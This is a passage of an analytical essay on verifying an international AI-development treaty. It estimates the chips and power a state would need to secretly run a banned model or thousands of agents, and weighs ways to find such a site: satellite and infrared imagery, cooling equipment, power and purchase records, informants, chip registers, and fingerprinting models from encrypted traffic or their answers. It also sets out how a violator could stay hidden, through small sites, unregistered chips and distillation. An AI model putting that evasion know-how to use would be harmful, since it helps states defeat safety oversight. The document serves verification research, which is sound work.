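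Ten thousand agents is no longer an extravagant number. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its main internal platform had been running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). On the example's assumptions, they would need about 2,400 H100s and 3 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so these agents would use 0.2% of it. The company has expanded since then, and its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

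The true number of chips is probably higher, because Anthropic's models may well be larger than the one in the example. Ten times as many active weights would require 24,000 chips. But 50 tokens per second around the clock may be too high for an agent that often waits for programs to finish. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, it would have written 4,000 tokens per decision, which is possible for a model that reasons at length but seems high as an average.

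AI research, the use that Scher and colleagues worry about most, takes compute for experiments as well as for agents, because the agents have to test their ideas by training models. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid automation of AI research, the leading company uses only 5 to 10% of its compute to run research agents, while 35% goes to their experiments and 20% to generating training data. In those proportions, a violator with 800 chips for agents would have 8,000 to 16,000 chips in total and draw 10 to 21 megawatts.

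This is a forecast for a company with abundant compute, and a violator could run fewer experiments if it accepted slower progress. But the verifier would still have some help in the worst case, because a programme to build superintelligence might need ten or twenty times as many chips as an espionage unit with the same number of agents, and much of the extra work would itself be training.

Using a model internally can also be more profitable than selling its output. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the price in mid-2026. Selling tokens at $2 per million brings in about $39,000 a year per chip. Patel was describing an AI that doesn't exist yet, and he acknowledged that engineers might be worth less if there were ten million more of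 them. But even at a fraction of his figure, an owner with enough useful work has little reason to look for customers.

| | Selling access | Running agents internally |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 270,000 users, 100,000 tokens a day each | 10,000 agents, 50 tokens per second each |
| Tokens a day | 27 billion | 43 billion |
| H100s | 500 | 800 |
| Power | 0.65 megawatts | 1 megawatt |
| Value per chip | $39,000 a year at $2 per million tokens | Depends on the work; over $250,000 on Patel's assumptions |
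| Outsiders who can question the model | Up to 270,000 | None |

Internal use can also be much smaller than this. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft exempts from registration, could run about 200 agents, and how much damage they could do depends on the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that monitoring inference is difficult because the verifier has to know about every copy of the model. They also thought that even relatively small data centres might need monitoring, although their example, about 5,000 chips, is more than six times the size of the cluster for 10,000 agents.

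### Why selling adds customers rather than buildings

The violator still has the chips it used for training when training ends. At half their rated speed, the 500 H100s in the example could complete the training run in just under five months. At 15 to 35% of rated speed, which Denain and Wu consider realistic, the run would take 7 to 16 months. The violator could then load the finished weights onto the same machines and start serving customers without buying more chips.

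A violator that wanted to train quickly would have more hardware than that. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would need about ten weeks to train this model, and could then serve 540,000 heavy users or run more than 12,000 agents. If experiments took up the same share of the violator's research budget as they did at OpenAI in 2024, its chips would have done several times as much computation as the final training run required by the time the model was ready. The site would already have more chips than most plans for internal use require.

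So a rival who missed the site during training would usually not see a new one appear at deployment. Power use might even fall, since chips waiting for data from memory generally draw less than chips calculating at full speed. The rival does have more time to find the site, because the same building stays in operation for as long as the model is in use. At about a megawatt, however, the site would be much harder to spot from orbit than those of the leading companies, which draw hundreds of times as much.

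Selling access to the model adds contacts with outsiders. Somebody has to advertise the service, take payment and answer complaints, and any of the 270,000 users can test the model or sell its answers to a foreign intelligence service. Encryption hides what users write but not that they are connecting to a server.

The volume of traffic would be unremarkable. A token is about four characters long, so the site would send out 1.2 megabytes of text per second, about as much data as two high-definition video streams. Sending the text in many small encrypted packets would multiply that figure several times, but it would still be normal for a business. A rival would learn more from the number and location of the people connecting.

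A state could avoid most of this exposure by selling to a few large customers. One company that ran 6,200 agents day and night would use the full output of the 500 chips. The violator would then have only one contract to conceal, but the customer's staff would still know they were using a model unknown to the public.

### How the footprint shrinks

All these figures describe one model at one moment, and the hardware needed for a given level of ability has been falling. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI lists distillation among the techniques that raise training compute and lower inference compute at constant performance, although the small model often loses some of the large one's ability.

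Training a smaller model on a larger model's output can greatly reduce the number of chips a violator needs for inference. Suppose the 160-billion-weight model writes a trillion tokens of training text for a model a tenth of its size. Writing the text takes 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes about 10^23, a total of 14% of the original training run. Running 10,000 agents then takes 80 chips instead of 800. If the treaty counted the small model's training run separately, that run would be a tenth of the prohibited size, so it would need approval but would not be illegal. A rule on finished models would therefore also have to cover models trained on their output.

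Small models have been catching up with frontier models quickly. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year. Such comparisons rely heavily on benchmark scores, which tend to overstate what small models can do, and the delay may be longer for difficult work. The trend also depends on companies being free to train and publish new models. The MIRI draft would slow it by limiting training and restricting research, but only among those who comply.

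Serving a large model has become cheaper too. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Anthropic, a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5, and typical workloads cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. The company attributes both reductions to a combination of lower prices and greater efficiency. If the 40% came entirely from efficiency, one new version would reduce the number of chips needed for 10,000 agents from 800 to 480.

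Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. Dividing OpenAI's power capacity by Epoch AI's estimates of its computing capacity gives 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023, 1.6 a year later and 1.1 at the end of 2025, an average fall of about a quarter a year. Epoch AI derived the computing capacity partly from the power figures, so the trend reflects its assumptions about which chips OpenAI was installing. If the trend continues, work that takes a megawatt today will take a little over half a megawatt in two years.

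Hardware has not become cheaper to rent. Rents for H100s rose 35% between January and October 2026, and those for the newer B200 rose 120%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour by late November. That is about three and a half times the October price of an H100, for a little over twice the rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. For now, better chips save a violator space and electricity but not money. High rents also increase the lawful income a violator gives up by keeping its chips hidden.

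Demand for tokens can offset gains in efficiency. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens for each task, and an owner who can run an agent on half the hardware may decide to run two. A violator with large ambitions may therefore keep all its chips busy however efficient they become. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers a related problem: extra inference could make a model much more capable without more training compute, which would weaken the treaty's thresholds.

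A violator with a fixed task gets harder to find as the task comes to need less hardware. If the hardware needed to run 10,000 agents of a given ability halved every year, it would fall from 800 H100s to 13 in six years, which is below the MIRI draft's registration limit. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last for decades if necessary.

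## Searching for undeclared data centres

A hidden site that runs 10,000 agents on 1 megawatt would be one small data centre among a great many. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, more than a hundred times as much as the hidden site. They also cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts and that thousands or tens of thousands are above 1 megawatt. Most of these data centres have no AI chips.

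With so many candidates, even a good search method produces many false alarms. Suppose the method never misses a hidden site and wrongly flags one ordinary data centre in a hundred. If there is one hidden site and it draws more than 10 megawatts, the verifier has about five false alarms to rule out. If it draws 1 megawatt and 10,000 data centres are at least that big, there are about a hundred false alarms, and any given alarm has about a 1% chance of being the hidden site. Factories and warehouses that resemble data centres would add more false alarms.

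Researchers have published only informal judgements of the smallest site a rival could find, but these are fairly consistent. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 chips, but that searching may work if only data centres with more than 50,000 chips (about 65 megawatts) matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no recognisable features.

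On this view, a state could hide far more than the 800 chips in the 1-megawatt case. By the proportions given earlier, an AI research programme with the same number of agents would need 8,000 to 16,000 chips. That is between 5,000 and 50,000, a range where the verifier can learn little from these judgements.

### What satellite photographs have shown

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that also tracks nuclear weapons, tested ordinary satellite images on two large data centres whose locations it already knew. One was under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and an area of 100,000 square metres. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and free images with a resolution of ten metres confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images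 from April to June showed builders still working on the foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The aerial photographs exposed the breach because the photographer knew the address and campaigners could compare the count with the permitted number, whereas a verifier looking for an undeclared site has no address or permitted number to work from.

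Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December it had reached 46%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of 30 to 79% for that figure, because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. So more than half of all AI compute is probably missing from the database, partly because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Most owners of the missing compute aren't trying to hide it. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would surely find more, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

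Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, news report, database or social media post. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of one county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta data centre in a business park. In both cases, the analysts already knew from other sources roughly where to look.

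Finding a site with no such lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even a very large data centre this way, because the buildings may be too generic. A big flat-roofed building with lorries around it is probably a warehouse. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres differ from warehouses and factories in combining cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Even if analysts find a data centre, Scher and Thiergart expect that satellite images won't show whether the chips inside are for AI. A photograph of the roof also can't show whether they are used for training or inference.

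A state could probably afford satellite images of a whole country, but examining them would be harder. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, and at that price one complete set for China would cost about $144 million. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centres in such images as still mostly conceptual. Small sites could also be hard to spot. At the power density planned for Ajman, a 1-megawatt site would occupy 1,000 square metres and would not need its own substation.

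Photographs also reveal construction better than operation. Clearing land and putting up a building changes the view from above for a year or more, but a finished data centre looks much the same every day. This seriously limits the use of photographs for catching a violator at the deployment stage, because the model can run at the site where it was trained.

### Cooling equipment

Large AI data centres need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that these sites can be found because massive chillers are hard to hide. Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting the cooling units, estimating the capacity of each from its type, size and fans, and dividing the total by a factor that allows for heat that doesn't come from the computers.

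Estimating a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment works well on known sites. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of other, less direct figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

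Mistakes can be much larger when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Those built to Amazon's standard design are an example, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

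A 1-megawatt site is far too small for the method. Each of the Omaha fans handles about 15 megawatts, so the hidden site would need only a fifteenth of one fan's capacity. Many ordinary commercial buildings have rooftop cooling units that size.

### Heat seen in infrared

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and infrared cameras can photograph warm buildings by day or night. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat is difficult to mask.

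There is still little published evidence that thermal imaging can find undeclared data centres. The Pulitzer Center reports that satellite images spanning 25 years show a heat island around a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, but the location of that data centre was never secret. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating, which requires flying a drone near it. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal camera with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects the camera to show useful detail at data centres but has left the question to future research.

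At that resolution, the roof of the 1-megawatt site would cover about 80 pixels. The site's heat output would roughly equal the midday sunlight falling on the roof, so it would be easiest to see at night. The verifier would also have to identify the source of heat under every other warm roof in the country. Smaller businesses such as bakeries and laundries give off heat, as do heavy industrial sites. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu also wants to sell its images for monitoring blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares.

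Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres may stand out because they stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day. This pattern could help exclude businesses that close in the evening, but not cold stores or factories that run around the clock. It also would not distinguish a bank's servers from AI chips, or inference from training.

### Electricity and generators

A rival could also look for unexplained electricity use, by obtaining the grid operator's data through espionage or by measuring activity on the grid. If it knows how much power reaches a site, it can estimate how many FLOP the site could perform. Wasil and colleagues think that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart think even 5,000 H100s would probably be too few to find this way, since they draw only about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. The 1-megawatt site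 would use a sixth of that.

Electricity data doesn't show what the electricity is used for, so any factory could cause a false alarm. Sites with their own generators might not appear in grid data. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly supply even hundreds of megawatts, though with some difficulty.

Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators usually burn diesel. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often indicates the site's peak power, although at the largest AI data centres it is increasingly well below that peak. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image that marked the substations for Colossus and gave their capacities.

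Part of Epoch AI's precision comes from American openness. A government hiding a data centre would not publish the permit, and in China the substations are often indoors, where satellites cannot see them. Even so, in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is also a known site, so the estimate does not show that outsiders could find an undeclared one.

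### Purchases and payments

AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so buying them leaves customs records, invoices and bank transfers. Unlike heat or electricity use, these records can show that someone bought AI chips specifically. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need. They also think governments could check what foreign buyers do with AI hardware, as the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already does for American weapons technology.

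Tracking purchases works best on large sums. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt, or about $30 million for a 1-megawatt site. Rahman believes that purchases worth millions to billions of dollars are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them, but a state has more ways to hide its spending. Lawful buyers, including dealers who resell the chips, would cause false alarms. A purchase record also doesn't show whether the buyer used the chips for training or inference.

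A rival can read its own export data and ask its allies for theirs, but it can get the violator's bank records only with the violator's help or through espionage. Foreign customs records also don't cover chips made in the violator's own country, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger.

### Informants and spies

People are the only source discussed here that could reveal everything the verifier wants to know. An engineer can say where the site is, which model it runs and whether the chips are training models or serving them. People can also reveal a site of any size, as long as somebody who knows about it talks.

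The usual model for encouraging informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme, which pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million. Scher notes that the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and suggests offering asylum to AI informants and their families. Informants against a hostile state might need asylum more than money.

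The chance that an insider will reveal a secret data centre depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 insiders, the chance of a leak is about 40% in one year and 78% over three years. With ten insiders, it is about 10% in one year and 26% over three. Real insiders aren't independent, because a state will pick people it trusts and may threaten those it doesn't. Still, the example shows why a small site with fewer insiders is safer for the violator, and why keeping a model in use for years is riskier than training it for a few weeks.

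Running a finished model probably takes fewer experts than creating one. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide can contribute to frontier AI development, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. A team that only keeps servers running may include none of these researchers.

Informants can also be mistaken or lie, as the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war showed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. They describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear, but consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

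The table compares the methods. Scher and Thiergart rate both kinds of satellite image, financial intelligence and human sources as highly feasible, and separately estimate that each could be ready within a year. Neither judgement is an estimate of how often the method would succeed.

| Method | Evidence of what it can find | Typical false alarms | Can it identify AI chips? | Help needed from others |
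|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 100 MW site at Ajman, location known | Warehouses, factories | No | None |
| Cooling equipment | Buildings of about 150 to 200 MW, locations known | Other data centres, industrial cooling | Only indirectly | None for counting; permits improve accuracy |
| Infrared images | Heat around one known site in Uruguay | Kilns, furnaces, bakeries | No | None |
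| Grid and generator data | 6 MW probably too small | Any large user of electricity | No | Published records, or spies |
| Purchases and payments | Better for large sums than small ones | Lawful buyers and dealers | Yes | Selling countries and banks |
| Human sources | No minimum size | Mistaken or dishonest informants | Yes | None, but legal protection helps |

Wasil and colleagues count satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as national technical means, because a state can use them without the suspect's approval. They found a way to evade each one. Under a stricter definition, which requires that a state need no one else's help, only satellites and the state's own spying, including interception of network traffic, qualify. Of these two, only spying can show that a building contains AI chips.

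### Counting chips instead of buildings

Because small data centres are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead, as does MIRI's *Summary* of their report. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory and follow it from owner to owner. A chip missing from its registered location would then be a warning sign, wherever it had gone. Tracking requires help from the countries that make the chips and a treaty partner that lets inspectors in to count them.

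Under the simplest version of the scheme, owners declare their chips and inspectors visit to check a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 800 out of 2.9 million registered chips had disappeared, inspectors who checked 11,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing. But if clerical errors affected one entry in a thousand, the same sample would also turn up about eleven innocent discrepancies.

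The alternative is for chips to report their own location. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent a state from extracting the key, and that better ones would take at least two years to develop.

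Rahman points out that if many chips stopped responding at once, that would itself alert the authorities, but 800 is not many. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a million chips would have 480 failures a day. Many faults are temporary, so a verifier could focus on chips that don't respond for weeks, but it would still have to tell stolen chips from broken ones.

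Chips sold before the treaty are the biggest gap. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that there were already a few million high-performance AI chips worldwide, and they knew of no central register. A new register would have to start with what owners choose to declare, checked against manufacturers' sales records, and random sampling from it can't reveal a chip that was never listed. Rahman expects the gap to last as long as these chips remain useful, because many of them can't be retrofitted with location checks. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a tamper-proof enclosure with its own secure processor, but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

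Outside estimates of capacity are also too imprecise to reveal the hidden site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents. An error of a factor of 1.4 would amount to tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, many times the hidden site's capacity.

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled are rough, because official records don't show them. By 2026 the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman describes as applying the SEC's system of rewards for whistleblowers to illegal chip exports. Senators evidently thought existing checks were missing too many illegal exports. A treaty violator wouldn't need to smuggle chips on a large scale, since 800 H100s fit in a hundred standard servers.

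### How the countermeasures rate against states

Rahman has rated six ways of stopping a developer who spreads a forbidden training run over many small sites. The table gives his ratings of each one's effectiveness against private groups and against states, and of its burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
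| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, backed by reasons but not by measured detection rates. Three of the six countermeasures rate lower against states, the other three rate the same, and none rates high against a state. Bandwidth limits and whistleblower programmes drop the most, from high to low. Rahman argues that a whistleblower programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another country's secret project.

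The ratings also need adjusting for a violator who runs a finished model at a single site. Whistleblowers are probably less useful than the table suggests, because Rahman assumed that a spread-out training run would need staff at hundreds of locations. Bandwidth limits would hardly matter, since a model that serves text sends very little data. The rating for the chip register should change least, because the register can help detect a missing chip whether it is used for training or inference. But a state that kept enough chips off the register from the start could run the model without any being reported missing.

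## Recognising an unknown model by its traffic and its answers

A violator who sells access to a banned model gives a rival two kinds of evidence that satellites can't provide: the encrypted traffic between customers and the server, and the model's answers, which anyone with an account can read. Researchers have used both to work out which model a service is running, which a verifier has to prove under a list rule. But most of their methods compare a model with a reference recorded earlier, and no such reference exists for a covertly trained model.

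### What encryption leaves visible

Each token of a chatbot's answer takes a small but noticeable time to compute, and most services send it as soon as it is ready so that the user doesn't have to wait, according to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025). Someone watching the connection therefore sees a series of packets whose spacing follows the model's pace. At 50 tokens per second, a packet leaves about every 20 milliseconds. The packets' sizes are informative too, because standard web encryption scrambles text without hiding its length. The encrypted size is the size of the text plus a constant, according to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025).

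Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, measured how quickly 16 small open models generated tokens on one graphics card. The fastest, with a billion weights, averaged 2.9 milliseconds per token, and the slowest, with nine billion, averaged 9.9. Even models of similar size had recognisably different timing. On an ordinary processor, the same models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token, so timing depends on the hardware as well as the model.

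Over the internet, with the server in Qatar and the user in Sweden, random delays were larger than the differences between models, so average timing no longer distinguished them. Alhazbi and colleagues then trained a neural network on 36 measures of packet timing and size. It could still recognise most of the small models, but it often confused closely related ones. They repeated the test with ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, training on about 50 minutes of traffic from each.

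Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran a larger test under easier conditions. They put ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights on their own server, sent each model 60 prompts a hundred times, and recorded the packets before crossing the internet could disturb them. Their program named the right model 97.7% of the time. Most of the information was in bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction, and measures of bursts alone identified the right model 94% of the time.

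Both groups also changed the conditions. The scores in the table aren't directly comparable, because Alhazbi and colleagues report F1, which combines false identifications and missed ones, while Pouryousef and colleagues report average accuracy across models.

| Experiment | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alhazbi and colleagues, ten commercial models | Another day | 85% |
| | Another country | 74% |
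| | Through a virtual private network | 71% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues, open models | 5 candidate models | 98.5% |
| | 20 candidate models | 92.2% |
| | Reworded prompts | 69.5%, down from 93.2% |
| | Different randomness settings | 75.0 to 88.8%, down from 93.2% |

All these scores are far better than guessing, which would be right 5 to 20% of the time. They measure accuracy from one short recording at a time, and a verifier could collect many.

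### From the laboratory to a country's traffic

In these experiments, every recording came from a model that was represented in the program's training data, a setup that Pouryousef and colleagues call a closed world. A program trained this way can only choose among those models, so it would give a covert model the name of the most similar one.

The recordings also contained only language-model traffic, already divided into separate conversations. A country's network also carries video, banking and everything else, and a rival sees only the part that crosses a cable or router it can tap. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that earlier research on recognising websites from encrypted traffic had the same problem, and its good laboratory results did not always carry over to real networks.

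As in the search for buildings, rare targets lead to false alarms. *Whisper Leak* illustrates this, though for the topics of conversations rather than the identity of models. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in a hundred wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations by packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, they projected that a program could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target.

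The projection rests on a small test. For several models, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls from 100% to 10.5% when the program has to find half the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would cause that drop. A program with no false alarms in a test of that size could still have an actual false-alarm rate of one in 800, which would produce about 13 false alarms for every target conversation in the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

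A service running an unlisted model is easier to detect than a single conversation with one, because a verifier can combine evidence from many conversations. The 500-chip service in the earlier example has up to 270,000 users, who all connect to the same site. Suppose a program flags 90% of conversations with unlisted models and 5% of conversations with listed ones. If the errors are independent, a few dozen conversations with one server are enough to tell whether its model is listed.

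But many of the errors won't be independent. Pouryousef and colleagues found that their program had learned to recognise the whole serving system. It could tell apart two models built on the same base, and most of its mistakes came from confusing models of different designs. A listed model running on unusual chips or software could therefore look unfamiliar in every conversation, and collecting more conversations wouldn't help the verifier.

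Traffic may be more useful for finding an undeclared site than for identifying a model. If an address that belongs to no declared data centre streams text to thousands of people at the pace of a language model, the verifier has a lead under the site rule, whichever model is running there. But the verifier would first have to distinguish language-model traffic from all other traffic, which none of these three experiments tested.

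Traffic can also help identify agents and what they are doing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an F1 score of 0.866 for AgentPrint, a system that recognises which agent produced a traffic recording. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of groups of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding, research and bargaining, and identified the task about 85% of the time. When the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data, accuracy fell to 52%. A verifier worried about automated AI research would want this information, but it would have to intercept the traffic between the agents and their model, and that traffic may never leave the building.

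Providers have honest reasons to obscure these patterns, which expose what customers are talking about, so a verifier couldn't treat obscuring them as a sign of guilt. OpenAI and Microsoft changed how they stream text after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. The three countermeasures the pair evaluated lowered their programs' scores by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on models that were hard to protect, and by more on some others. One countermeasure doubles or triples the volume of traffic, which a service that sends about a megabyte per second could easily handle.

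### Asking a model questions

A rival with an account can study the model's answers directly. Fingerprinting uses questions that different models answer in characteristically different ways. Asking the model its name proves little, since the operator can tell it what to reply.

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about taste to tell models apart. When four models were asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four chose the lion every time. When they were asked to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials and Kimi K2.6 the lion in all 20, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18 and Gemini 3.7 Flash the zebra in 17. Because the wording and the options both matter, Yan and colleagues had language models propose questions and then remove options until the remaining ones separated the models well.

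To build a reference, they ask a known model each question 50 times and record how often it picks each option. When an unknown model answers, the program calculates how probable that set of answers would be for each known model. If p_m(a) is the share of trials in which model m chose answer a, then the likelihood for model m is:

L(m) = p_m(a₁) × p_m(a₂) × … × p_m(aₙ)

The program selects the model with the highest likelihood. One answer of "elephant" is weak evidence, but with ten answers the program identified the right model 99% of the time among 25 models from ten families. A new reference costs between $4.50 and $17, so a verifier could build a library of references for hundreds of models for a few thousand dollars.

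Open-ended questions can also identify a model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends questions designed to bring out differences between models and passes the replies to a trained classifier. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. The classifier, as described in the paper, assigns the replies to an entry on a fixed list of versions, so it has the same closed-world limitation as the traffic experiments.

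### Models wrapped in other software

Customers often reach a model through an agent, which adds its own instructions and controls what the model sees. Yan and colleagues tested seven models inside four popular agents, using references recorded outside the agents. On average, they identified the model correctly 94.1% of the time with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. With ten answers, accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 inside the agent OpenClaw, at 67.1%, but it rose to 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw's instructions include a warning not to trust outside content, which Yan and colleagues think may have changed the model's choices.

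Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, identified models by how they behaved on coding tasks. They gave a coding agent six small tasks and recorded whether it checked its own changes, how it recovered from a failed command, and what it did when the instructions contradicted the tests. They picked the right model from 24, spanning eight families, 91 to 99% of the time, depending on the agent software. They needed separate references for each piece of software.

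The method can also return the verdict "unknown". Balanced accuracy fell to about 80% when the test included models without a reference that came from the same families as the models with one. Covert models may well be similarly close to listed ones, because a company that secretly trains a model will probably use much of the same data, code and staff as for its lawful models.

### Comparing two services and tracing descent

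Some tests don't need specially designed questions. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester sends the same prompts to two services, collects many answers from each, and checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution, which is a standard problem in statistics. If they differ more than chance would normally produce, the tester concludes that the services aren't equivalent.

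Such a test may be too sensitive for a verifier. The published dataset of a million answers includes models whose owners have quantised them (stored the weights with less precision to save memory) or watermarked them (added a hidden statistical pattern to the text). Both changes are lawful and can alter the distribution of answers, so a verifier who finds a difference still has to find out whether it comes from such a change or from another model.

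*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) presents Anubis, a tool that calculates how probable a set of programs is under a given model and tests whether most of them came from that model. A verifier could apply this approach to leaked or published output without an account. It needs the listed model's probabilities, which a treaty could require owners to provide. It also needs a collection of texts that come mostly from a single model, and people often edit what a model writes.

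Provenance tests check whether one model descends from another, for example through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts). Such descendants are common and mostly lawful, so a verifier will want to rule them out before accusing anyone. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, their method found 80 to 90% of the real descendants, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified as related were correct.

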